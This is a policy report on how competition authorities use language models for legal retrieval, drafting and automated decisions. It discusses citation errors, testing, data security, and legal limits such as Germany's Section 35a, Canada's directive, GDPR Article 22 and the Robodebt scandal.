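If the system fetches the two closest passages, the model receives the companies' argument and the description of the factories, but not the Commission's conclusion. It may well answer that all hospital beds form one market and cite a real decision, with the correct paragraph number. An official who clicks on the citation will find a paragraph that appears to confirm the answer, and would have to read on to learn that the Commission never accepted the argument. The risk is especially high with merger decisions, which usually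 set out the companies' view before the Commission's own and often leave the market definition open.

Developers can reduce the problem by fetching the neighbouring passages as well, or by labelling each passage with details such as its case number and the heading "view of the companies". *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines systems that add similar labels. It measures document retrieval mismatch, which is the rate at which passages come from the wrong document, and span recall, which is the share of the correct text that the system finds. The answer about hospital beds would score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second, so an agency needs both.

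France's competition authority has a system that lets investigators question its case database in ordinary language and can draw on the collection of more than 6,200 documents described earlier. Singapore's Competition and Consumer Commission launched a Merger Decision Bot in March 2025. According to *AI ubiquitous in global antitrust enforcement, report finds* (McClimont, 2025), the bot ran on GPT-4o mini and answered case handlers' questions from the agency's merger guidelines and past merger decisions, with citations. GPT-4o mini is the same small model whose scores for earnings calls varied so much when researchers repeated the question. Retrieval gives the model better material but doesn't make it more consistent, so Singapore's officials would benefit from asking important questions more than once.

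MLex's *AI is both a concern and a tool for Singapore's competition regulator* describes simpler tools that the same agency had built earlier. One sorts complaints into common themes, and another compares documents for similarity. These tools don't generate text, so they can't invent a precedent, and they may be enough for an official who only wants to find the five most similar cases.

Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026), the academic project behind the agencies' annual accounts, offers a more ambitious design. Its director, Schrepel, loaded all the European Commission's competition decisions from 1977 to 2025 into a system that links them by legal doctrine. A case handler can ask for a page on any theme, or check a draft for contradictions with earlier decisions before a court finds them. According to the project, an agency can build its own version in a few hours with very little technical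 skill.

It also says that the system doesn't invent cases. That is plausible, because software can compare every cited case with a list of real ones, but the bed example contained no invented case either. The system also saves answers to follow-up questions as new pages in its knowledge base. A wrong answer would look like any other page, and later answers may rely on it. May warns more generally that incorrect information could enter an agency's internal databases and distort what it knows later. An agency could avoid most of the risk by letting the system retrieve only original decisions, never its own earlier answers. It should also mark decisions that a court has annulled. Schrepel's system can include appeal rulings, but somebody has to add them.

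New guidelines create a similar problem. Once the Commission's new text is in an index, the old guidelines have to stay there too, because readers need them to understand about two decades of decisions and they still apply to mergers notified before 2027. A question about innovation will match passages from both versions, so the system has to use the merger's notification date as well as the topic.

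### How often legal models are wrong

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) summarises the best-known figures, which come from two earlier studies. Commercial legal research tools that used retrieval gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, while general-purpose models without such tools did so at least 58% of the time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the range for the general-purpose models, on questions about US federal court cases, as 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All of these systems are several generations old, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current models, but the comparison suggests that retrieval removes many errors and leaves a good number behind.

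Newer models have improved in general, but their citations may have improved less. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was six times less likely to make a factual error than its earlier model o3, as May notes. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A model may get better at stating the law while still citing the wrong case for it, which matters to an agency that has to defend its reasons in court. GPT-5.1 has since been superseded, so an agency needs to test the model it uses.

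*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters that involve AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list shows that professionals still file text they haven't checked, years after the first well-publicised sanctions. It doesn't give an error rate, because the number of legal documents that people write with AI has surely grown as well, and nobody counts the correct ones.

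A system's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether a study counts errors by paragraph or by claim. If a paragraph on hospital beds contains five claims and four are right, the whole paragraph counts as an error under the first method, but the system scores 80% under the second. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test that checks each claim separately, using recent appeal judgments and deliberately difficult examples. Counting by claim is more useful to an agency because an official can correct the wrong claim and keep the other four.

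The wording of a question can also cause errors. If an official asks which decision held that intensive care beds are a separate market, the question presupposes that one did. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, which deals with people who represent themselves in court, says a model is likely to build its answer on a user's mistaken legal premise. Officials know more law than most such litigants, but they also form theories about their cases and may look for support. A good system should be able to answer that it found no such decision. An agency can test this easily by asking about precedents that it knows don't exist.

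May worries that rarer errors might increase the overall risk, because officials who seldom see one will become less careful. This can happen, but only within limits. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and officials catch nine out of ten, 1% of drafts go out with a serious error. If a better model makes a serious error in only 1% of drafts, the result can't be worse than that, even if officials stop checking. May's worry is stronger for agencies with excellent reviewers. If officials caught 98% of the old model's errors but catch only half of the better model's, the share of drafts that go out with a serious error rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

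### Drafting summaries, assessments and decisions

A drafting system takes the filing, the documents officials have marked as relevant, the retrieved precedents and the agency's template, and writes the text section by section. The language model predicts likely words whether it is copying a sales figure from the notification or generating one that only looks right, and a reader cannot tell the two apart from the draft alone.

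Summaries can mislead without containing a false statement, even though they seem the safest use. Suppose that 60 hospitals reply to the officials' questions about the bed merger and 57 have no objection. It would be accurate to summarise the replies as "the great majority of customers raised no concerns". But if the three that objected are the only ones that buy intensive care beds, an official who relies on that summary may clear a harmful merger. Asking the system to list every objection, with the hospital's name and what it buys, would make this less likely.

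For a legal assessment, developers can give the model a rubric, or fixed list of criteria. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* describes an agent, designed for Canadian and Quebec law, that uses a rubric to score a text against a defined body of law. Its developers compare the scores with a human annotation. This approach suits checking whether a merger filing is complete, but it suits the main question in a merger much less well, because the Merger Regulation lists what officials must weigh without giving the weights. A rubric that awarded points for market share and barriers to entry would set those weights in advance, and the draft might not show that anyone had chosen them.

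| Error in the draft | How it might appear in the bed merger | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A decision on hospital beds that nobody ever issued | Software that looks up each case number |
| Wrong fact | The two companies' EU sales, swapped | Comparison with the notification |
| Missed exception | The turnover test without the two-thirds rule | A checklist, or an official who knows the rule |
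| Misused source | A real decision, cited for an argument that the Commission never accepted | Reading the passage in context |
| Omission | No mention of the three hospitals that objected | Reading the hospitals' replies |

The checks further down the table take more work. A program can do the first in seconds, but the last requires an official to read the replies that the summary was meant to save them from reading. If an agency reports only how often its system invents cases, its report therefore covers only the error that is easiest to catch.

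Errors also build up across stages. Suppose the ranking finds the decisive email in 90% of cases, the retrieval finds the right precedent in 90%, and the draft uses both correctly in 90%. If these failures are independent, all three stages succeed in only 73% of cases. Officials on the bed merger should therefore check the selected documents before anyone searches for precedents, and check the precedents before the system drafts. If they read only the finished draft, they will see well-written reasons that fit the evidence it mentions, and will have no reason to suspect that the ranking missed the decisive email.

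### What agencies have built and tested

Canada's Competition Bureau is developing COMPASS (Competition AI Secure System), a generative AI platform for large case files. It can summarise documents and analyse computer code, which is useful when the evidence includes a company's pricing software. According to McClimont, the Bureau designed it to handle sensitive information after citing "limitations and security risks" in other companies' models. By 2025 the Bureau's digital enforcement branch had 55 members, a number few other agencies could match.

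The Competition Bureau has also used AI to help draft a public document, a summary of responses to a consultation on AI and competition, which it published in January 2025. This was a sensible place to begin because a mistake would not have blocked any company's merger. The Bureau also made the submissions available, except where someone had asked for confidentiality, so a respondent who felt misrepresented could point to the original.

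Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection compared GPT-4 with human analysts in a review of website components. It reported "high consistency", and said that the model had found the patterns that the analysts had found and occasionally some that people had overlooked. McClimont's account gives no sample size or error rates, and consistency alone can mislead. If analysts flag 5 components out of 100 and the model flags 5 different ones, they still agree on the 90 that neither flagged. Two reviewers who each flagged 5 at random would agree on about as many. The extra finds are more interesting, provided that someone other than the model confirmed them. The office also praised the model's "unbiased precision", which is too generous because training data can bias a model, even though it doesn't get tired.

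Luxembourg's competition authority has worked with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, a public research institute, since September 2024. The first phase produced a digital assistant. In September 2026 the partners announced a second phase, in which they will build a prototype that combines AI agents that process many documents with interactive graphics that show how information is connected. They plan to compare several kinds of AI, including language models, and to measure the effect on time, effort and the quality of results (Chronicle.lu, *AI Collaboration to Accelerate Competition Investigations in Luxembourg*, 2026). Marco Estanqueiro, the authority's vice-president, said the tool would leave legal assessment and decisions "firmly in human hands".

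That promise will be easier to keep for decisions than for assessment. One of the project's aims is for an agent to identify "certain behaviours or patterns" in a file, which already involves a first assessment of what the documents mean. The planned measurements are more valuable than the promise, because only a measure of quality will show whether investigators are finishing sooner but missing more.

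Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms and markets, is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in a draft speech for 22 October 2026 that AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while difficult judgments would stay with human specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Finding gaps is an attractive use for an agency with reason to fear omissions, because if the software wrongly reports that a document is missing from a file, an official loses only a few minutes looking for it.

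Schrepel and Ribera Martinez found that some of the 30 agencies in their 2026 report gave precision, recall and false-positive rates for their tools, which agencies had almost never done before. These measures work well for screening and document ranking, where an item is either relevant or not. They also apply to retrieval if someone has marked the correct passages. But a draft assessment of the bed merger has no precision or recall, because two good officials might disagree about it, so experienced officials would need to grade it.

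### Testing a system before officials rely on it

Filings that arrived after the model's training ended are a better test of the system than older ones. If the agency gives the system 50 old filings and compares its drafts with the decisions that the agency issued, it must first remove those decisions from the archive that the system searches, or the system will find the answers there. The agency usually cannot remove them from the model's training data as well. Any developer can download France's decisions from Hugging Face, so a model may have learned them in advance and do much worse on a new case.

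Fifty drafts is also a small sample. If officials find no serious error in them, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 drafts without a serious error to show that the rate is probably below 1%. A large agency could collect that many simple mergers within a couple of years, but a small one might never do so and therefore has good reason to share its tests with other agencies.

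The graders should not know which drafts came from the system, since they might be harsher on a machine or more impressed by its fluent prose. Mixing in some decisions by colleagues also gives the agency an error rate for people, which it probably doesn't have. May suggests comparing the resources that a task such as a document review takes with and without AI. That comparison should include the time officials spend checking and correcting, because a draft produced in ten seconds may save nothing if it takes two days to verify.

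Passing a test is also weak evidence that a system can handle harder cases. May recommends trying new uses in a contained setting, like the "sandboxes" in which some regulators let companies test products, but cautions that small-scale success may not carry over. For example, doing well on a case about mattress makers and bed makers does not show that a system can assess a merger between two AI companies.

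### What may enter a model

The bed makers' notification contains prices, customer lists and plans that each wants to keep from competitors. When an official pastes a page of it into an online chatbot, the text goes to another company's computers, possibly in another country. That company might store it, use it for training or have it stolen in a cyberattack. May considers the risk greatest when the data leave the agency's jurisdiction, which often happens with international cloud services. Several authorities have therefore built tools inside their own systems.

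No law deals specifically with the use of AI by competition authorities, and Schrepel and Ribera Martinez report that some agencies have begun to write their own rules on what staff may put into a model. The agencies differ in what they allow. A sensible rule would distinguish at least between published decisions, internal notes and companies' secrets, and would treat a cartel member's confession as the most sensitive material. It should also cover the agency's own plans, such as a list of companies that officials intend to raid, which contains no business secrets but would ruin the inspection if it leaked.

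Some providers offer "zero data retention", which means that, with some exceptions, they don't store the user's questions or the model's answers. This protects secrets but can leave no record of how a draft was produced. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026 that mentions zero data retention, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what its AI system did and what people instructed it to do, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memorandum creates no new duties, even for companies, and doesn't cover the department's own tools, but an agency that investigates companies by this standard would find it awkward not to meet it.

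An agency can have both secrecy and a record if it keeps the log itself. For each draft in the bed case, the log should contain the model version, the instructions, the passages the system retrieved, the output, and the officials' changes. Officials can't reliably recreate this record by repeating the question later, because the same model can give a different answer and the provider may have replaced it. The record of changes can also help an agency check whether officials review the drafts, since an official who approved 200 drafts without changing a word either received very good drafts or was not reading them.

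### Building or buying

McClimont reports that Canada, Austria, Italy and Luxembourg had created their own language models, while Singapore and Poland used OpenAI's. The first four probably adapted existing models rather than training new ones from scratch. May thinks authorities are unlikely to spend the millions needed to train a leading model, and expects those that build in-house to start from relatively open models released by others. They can then adapt the model and run it on their own computers, without sending questions to its developer. Open models tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, so an agency may have to choose between better answers and tighter control over its data.

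Authorities also have to choose where a system runs. Italy's uses a national cloud for public bodies, while Colombia's and Pakistan's use Microsoft Azure. The choice matters more to a competition authority than to most other public bodies because it may one day investigate its supplier. May mentions the danger of relying on tools that companies in a case control or influence. An authority investigating Microsoft would have to explain why the evidence was on Microsoft's computers, even if Microsoft never looked at a file, and it couldn't quickly move a working system elsewhere.

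Smaller vendors raise a similar issue because some products for competition lawyers began inside law firms, including Aiscension, which DLA Piper developed. A law firm that defends companies against cartel charges would benefit from knowing what an agency's software tends to miss. May advises agencies to check that suppliers are independent of anyone with an interest in their cases.

May argues that building a tool in-house lets an agency fit it to its work and better understand how it functions. The agency's engineers can also help with cases about technology, such as when a company claims that its pricing algorithm can't do what the agency suspects. But building requires specialists, who are hard to recruit and keep. In 2025 Austria's unit had four IT experts and planned to add two data scientists, and technology of this kind was already the authority's third-largest category of spending.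 Brazil's authority relied on staff borrowed from other public bodies, who "frequently depart for better opportunities". An agency can also become as dependent on the few people who understand its in-house system as it would have been on a vendor, which becomes a problem when they leave.

Buying a system is quicker than building one, and the vendor pays for most of the development. But the vendor can also change the model. An agency that tested a system in March may be using a different one under the same name in June, and the error rates it measured would no longer apply. A contract should require notice of changes, allow the agency to repeat its tests before switching to the new version, and let it take its logs and archive to another supplier.

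An agency doesn't have to make the same choice between building and buying for every task. A retrieval system for published decisions handles no confidential information and, if Stanford's estimate is even roughly right, is easy to build. An agency could build that part, keep the index in a standard format, and buy the language model that writes the answers. It could then fairly easily replace the model, the part that becomes outdated fastest.

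### Rules from the top, and the official who signs

May mainly recommends that an agency's leadership set a strategy before staff begin to experiment. The leadership would identify the risks of all likely uses, decide which it will accept, and approve each use against common principles. The British competition authority's principles, for example, are safety, ethics, transparency and accountability. Each proposal would state what the tool is for and what could go wrong. The strategy should also explain how a successful trial will spread to the rest of the agency, because otherwise only a few enthusiasts may ever use AI. May also warns that an internal policy document will achieve little if nobody tests how it works in practice.

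The best argument for this approach is that officials will use AI anyway. An official with a deadline can upload a long report to a free chatbot and paste the summary into a case note. The head of the agency then unknowingly signs a decision that rests partly on an untested tool. A ban alone is unlikely to help, because such use is hard to monitor. Officials are more likely to obey the rules if the agency offers an approved tool that is nearly as good.

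Central approval can also send officials back to the free chatbot, for example if a committee takes six months to approve a tool for summarising public annual reports. Case handlers know which parts of their work are tedious, and often have better ideas than the leadership about where AI would help. May partly concedes these points by warning against excessive caution and recommending small trials. An agency could reasonably let staff experiment with public documents under general rules, but require approval for each use that involves confidential evidence or produces text for a decision.

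Someone at the agency must also answer for the draft, because the vendor won't and the model can't. The agency is legally responsible for its decision, but responsibility within it easily becomes unclear when a model wrote the text, a junior official edited it and a head of unit approved it. Courts have been stricter with lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that US appeal courts punish unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. Texas has proposed that signing a court filing should certify that its citations, quotations and accounts of earlier rulings are not fabricated.

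Agencies could adopt a version of the Texas rule. The official who signs the clearance of the bed merger would confirm having opened every cited source and compared every figure with the file. These checks wouldn't reveal anything the draft left out, and some officials would sign without doing them. But the rule would make the signing official responsible for explaining any error that a competitor's lawyer found.

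### Sharing the work

Most of these tasks are the same in every agency, and May argues that authorities working alone will duplicate each other's efforts. The smallest authorities may be unable to do them at all. In January 2026 the EU began co-funding the Digital Transformation in Competition Law Enforcement (DICE) project, which is meant to narrow the gaps between authorities and improve the AI capabilities of 15 of them. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI use by competition watchdogs on the rise* (2026) describes the project, drawing on an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

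May proposes that agencies develop tools jointly, by lending staff or pooling money for a contractor, as well as exchanging experience. Sharing software is easier than sharing a running system, because agencies using the same system would have to keep their confidential files separate and agree on how to divide scarce computing time. Differences in law also make sharing harder. A drafting template for the Commission, which decides cases itself, is of little use to an authority that has to persuade a judge.

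A joint test collection might be a better first project than a joint tool. If fifteen authorities each contributed twenty decided mergers, they would have 300 cases, more than any of the smaller ones could collect alone. They would have to remove business secrets or let each authority run the test on its own premises and share only the results. They would also need to agree on what counts as a serious error, which would be useful even if they never built anything together.

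## Decisions a machine may take alone

A system that drafts complete clearances needs only a small change to send them out without an official's approval. Whether an agency may make that change depends on the law. Under German law, the test is whether the decision leaves the authority any room for judgment, while under Canadian rules it is how much harm a wrong decision could do. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions in every field, but only when they are about people.

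### Laws that ask about discretion

Ludwigs and Velling note that Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue fully automated administrative acts since 1 January 2017. An administrative act is an authority's binding decision in an individual case. The section, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that another legal provision permit the automation and that the authority have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

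Discretion is the freedom to choose an outcome. A margin of assessment applies at an earlier step, when an authority judges whether the facts fit a vague legal term, and the courts accept its answer within limits. Grading an exam is the textbook example.

Notices for Germany's broadcasting fee are much easier to automate. The fee is the same for every dwelling, so a program mainly needs records of who lives where and who has paid. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue these notices automatically, under the same condition about discretion and assessment.

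The state of Baden-Württemberg adopted its own section 35a in 2021. The same law (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021) required authorities that use automated systems to consider facts that a party reports and that matter to the individual case, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up. If the bed makers wrote in a cover letter that they had just agreed to sell a factory, an authority under this rule would have to consider the letter, even if its program read only the boxes on the form.

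The German test is less strict than it looks, because German courts normally review vague legal terms in full and recognise a margin of assessment only in exceptional fields. A decision can therefore require difficult judgment and still leave the authority no margin in the legal sense. In such cases the other condition, that a lawmaker must choose the field in which machines may decide, matters more.

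Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 lists automatic decisions among the ways an authority can decide, and the Act has no test of discretion. Norway's lawmakers were trying to exclude discretionary decisions from automation when Galetta and Hofmann (2023) examined their plans in *Evolving AI-based automation*. Scholars they cite reported that Norway had already automated most tax decisions about individuals, most housing benefit decisions and more than 70% of decisions on applications to the state's educational loan fund.

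Galetta and Hofmann consider it almost impossible to separate true discretion from the ordinary openness of legal language. They call it an illusion that removing discretion puts decisions beyond doubt, because whoever programmed the software interpreted the law in doing so. For example, a program that applies the turnover test to the bed merger needs a rule for a factory that each company half owns, and a programmer may have chosen that rule without knowing it was a legal question.

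This is a good reason for lawyers to check the program, but the line is still useful. An age limit of 18 clearly leaves no discretion, while the choice of which cartel to pursue leaves a lot. A legislature can deal with the harder cases in between one field at a time, as the German rule requires.

### Canada's four levels of impact

Canada's federal government regulates automation according to its consequences. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers roughly 97 federal institutions and applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies whether a system makes an administrative decision or only helps an official make one, even if it just produces a summary or score that the official reads before deciding. Those affected, whom the directive calls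 clients, include businesses.

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The questions on data and on impact are worth the most, with up to 55 and 52 points. The system's impact level depends on its score as a percentage of the maximum risk score.

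| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Share of maximum score | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person must take the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | 76–100% | A person must take the final decision |

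The last column follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The latest amendment listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, made on 24 June 2025, was meant to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior staff. A 2024 draft of that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the boundary between levels II and III. It added that people should take part in quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override the system. At the upper levels, they would have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The draft also assigned approval of new systems to an assistant deputy minister at levels I and II, the deputy head of the department at level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers,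 at level IV.

A department can move some systems from level III to level II, where no person has to take the final decision, by adopting measures such as audit trails and consultations. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%) would then drop from level III to level II, with 76.5 points (45%). These measures may be valuable, but they don't make a wrong decision any easier to reverse.

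The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer if they don't know the answer. A department that has never found out how its software reaches its results could therefore get a lower score than one that found out and reported a problem. Publishing the results offers some protection, since outsiders can see the answers.

Another weakness is that a company may find it harder to rely on the Canadian directive in court than on a German statute. Mabkhout argues that directives of this kind guide officials' discretion but are not legally binding. However, a directive is easier to update than a statute, and Canada has already amended this one three times.

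The US federal government also classifies AI by its consequences. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

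The American rule has one category instead of four levels. If a system's output was the principal basis for a decision, the system stays in that category even when an official signs the decision. It is less clear whether a forecast about hospital beds affects "rights or safety" as the memorandum uses the phrase. An agency could argue that a merger is about prices, and a hospital could reply that having fewer intensive care beds affects safety.

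### Article 22 and a credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Such rules predate current AI, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that the EU's earlier Data Protection Directive also regulated automated decisions.

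The word "solely" would make Article 22 easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough. The European data protection authorities have therefore said in their guidelines that an organisation can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, as *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) recalls. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, draws on the same guidelines for the distinction between meaningful intervention and a token gesture. An official who clicks "approve" on each output without considering it does not turn an automated decision into a human one. (How often officials really consider what they approve is a matter for the next section.)

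In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), two organisations shared the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA gave only general information and pointed out that the bank made the decision. The bank had only the score and could not have explained the calculation.

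On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a loan. The judges read "decision" broadly because, on a narrow reading, neither the scoring agency nor the bank would have had to answer for the calculation. They also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition with exceptions, so a person doesn't have to object first. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) uses the same idea in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, which asks, among other things, whether the person involved has the authority to change the outcome.

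The same could happen with a screening program. Suppose a competition authority gives a bidder a collusion score of 0.95 and sends the score to a hospital, which excludes the bidder from its tenders because of it. If the bidder is a self-employed technician, the authority's score could count as the decision under SCHUFA, even though the authority did not exclude the bidder itself.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if the bidder is a company, because the GDPR protects natural persons with regard to their personal data, and a company's turnover and market share are not personal data. The bed makers therefore couldn't invoke Article 22 against an automated prohibition of their merger. Article 24 of the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which covers the European Commission, has the same limit. Companies have to rely on general administrative law instead, including the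 duty to give reasons.

The difference is defensible, because data protection rules exist to protect dignity and private life, which a bed manufacturer doesn't have. But a wrong merger decision also affects people. If a program wrongly cleared the merger and a hospital had to close a ward because beds became too expensive, its patients would have no claim under Article 22 either, because the program never processed data about them.

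Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026). The new rules generally allow significant automated decisions if there are safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision before a person, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that it states when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Neither change extends the protection to companies.

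### Robodebt

The best-documented failure of automated decisions is the Australian government scheme known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records, and demanded money back from those it believed it had overpaid. The program divided a person's annual income by the 26 fortnights in a year and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in each.

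Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Under this example's invented rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 earned in the same fortnight.

| For each fortnight on benefit | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
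| Reduction in the benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| **Alleged debt for 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **13 × 400 = A$5,200** |

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but gets a demand for A$5,200. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but people who move on and off benefits seldom have one.

The debts were unlawful because Australian law based the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. The government also reversed the burden of proof by asking people to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old, and using the average if they could not. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that it had no proper basis for such a debt.

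When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the number of people affected at about 433,000 and the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. Ministers and senior officials had nevertheless let the scheme continue for years. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving demands.

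The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions by government. Authorities would have to tell people in plain language that they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Privacy law imposes a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in significant automated decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes this reform as less stringent than Article 22. The reform also wouldn't have prevented Robodebt, because telling people that a program makes decisions doesn't stop it from issuing false debts.

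Robodebt was rule-based software with no machine learning, at the simple end of the range that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* describes. A more capable program would have made the same error if officials had programmed it to divide annual income by 26.

Germany's discretion test might not have stopped the scheme, because a calculation involves no discretion. Its requirement for explicit legal permission would have been more useful, since the government would have had to ask parliament, where somebody might have asked about people with irregular work. The Canadian guide exempts systems from assessment if they apply straightforward criteria set out in law. Averaging was not in the law, so a Canadian department would have had to assess a system that used it, and large debts for people with little money should have scored highly.

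Harm on this scale doesn't require full automation either. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm assessed the risk of fraud but did not take the decisions, so a law that regulates only fully automated decisions would not have covered them. *When is a decision automated* recounts that thousands of families went into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

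### The bed merger under both tests

Some of an agency's work on a merger looks as mechanical as charging a broadcasting fee. The table shows how both tests apply to three tasks from a merger case and one from a cartel case.

| Task | Does it leave discretion? | What could an error cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that every box on the form is filled in | No | A few days |
| Comparing turnover with the thresholds | No, once the figures are established | A review that nobody needed, or a merger that escapes review |
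| Clearing a simple merger | Formally little, but the market has to be defined | Higher prices for years |
| Calculating a cartel fine | Yes, in most of its inputs | Tens of millions of euros |

The Government of Canada excludes checks for missing mandatory fields from its directive because it considers them routine clerical work. A program could therefore return the bed makers' form if they had left the turnover box empty. But if the box for "competing products" contains one vague sentence, an official has to judge whether that is enough. That judgment determines when the Commission's deadline starts to run.

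The turnover test resembles the guide's example of a program that applies a legal age limit of 18. But Robodebt shows how a program can misapply a simple rule by filling a gap in the data. Suppose a company reports its sales for the whole EU but not for each country, and the program divides them evenly among the 27 member states. A company with 70% of its EU sales in Germany would then appear to have less than 4% there, so the two-thirds exception, which depends on sales in a single member state, would never apply. A safe program has to stop and request the missing figures.

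Simple mergers are the most obvious candidate for automatic clearance, because the European Commission has published criteria for them, but somebody still has to decide which market definitions are plausible. Under the Commission's 2023 notice on simplified treatment, a merger between competitors generally qualifies if their combined market share is below 20%, and one between a supplier and a customer if their shares are below 30%. The companies must stay below the limit on every plausible market definition. Two merging bed makers, for example, might have a combined 18% of all hospital beds but 45% of intensive care beds, and would then exceed the limit if intensive care beds are plausibly a separate market. The companies write the filing themselves and would prefer the widest definition.

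The German test would allow a fully automated clearance only if a statute permitted it and the law left no margin of judgment in defining the market. EU courts allow the Commission such a margin, so a similar test in EU law would rule out automatic clearance at present. The legislature could change this by making the share thresholds and a fixed list of markets binding. The Commission would then lose the freedom it has under the present notice to look more closely at a merger that meets the thresholds but seems dangerous.

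The Canadian test might well allow a program to clear simple mergers alone. If the program scored 60 of the 169 risk points, or 36%, it would be at level II, which permits this. However, its clearances would be hard to reverse, which counts against it. The Merger Regulation lets the Commission revoke a clearance for something the companies did wrong, but not for a mistake by its own software. The companies may also have closed a factory before anybody notices the mistake. The Canadian questionnaire grades a whole system rather than each case, so a program that handled both simple and difficult mergers would need a grade that suits the difficult ones.

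An agency could limit the risk to companies by letting the program clear mergers but never refuse or prohibit them. The hospitals would still be exposed to harmful mergers, because no merging company will complain about a clearance it should not have received. If the program cleared 300 mergers a year and three were harmful, officials who re-examined 30 at random would have only about a 27% chance of finding any of the three. They would do better to choose cases in which a slightly narrower market definition would have pushed the merging companies' share above the threshold.

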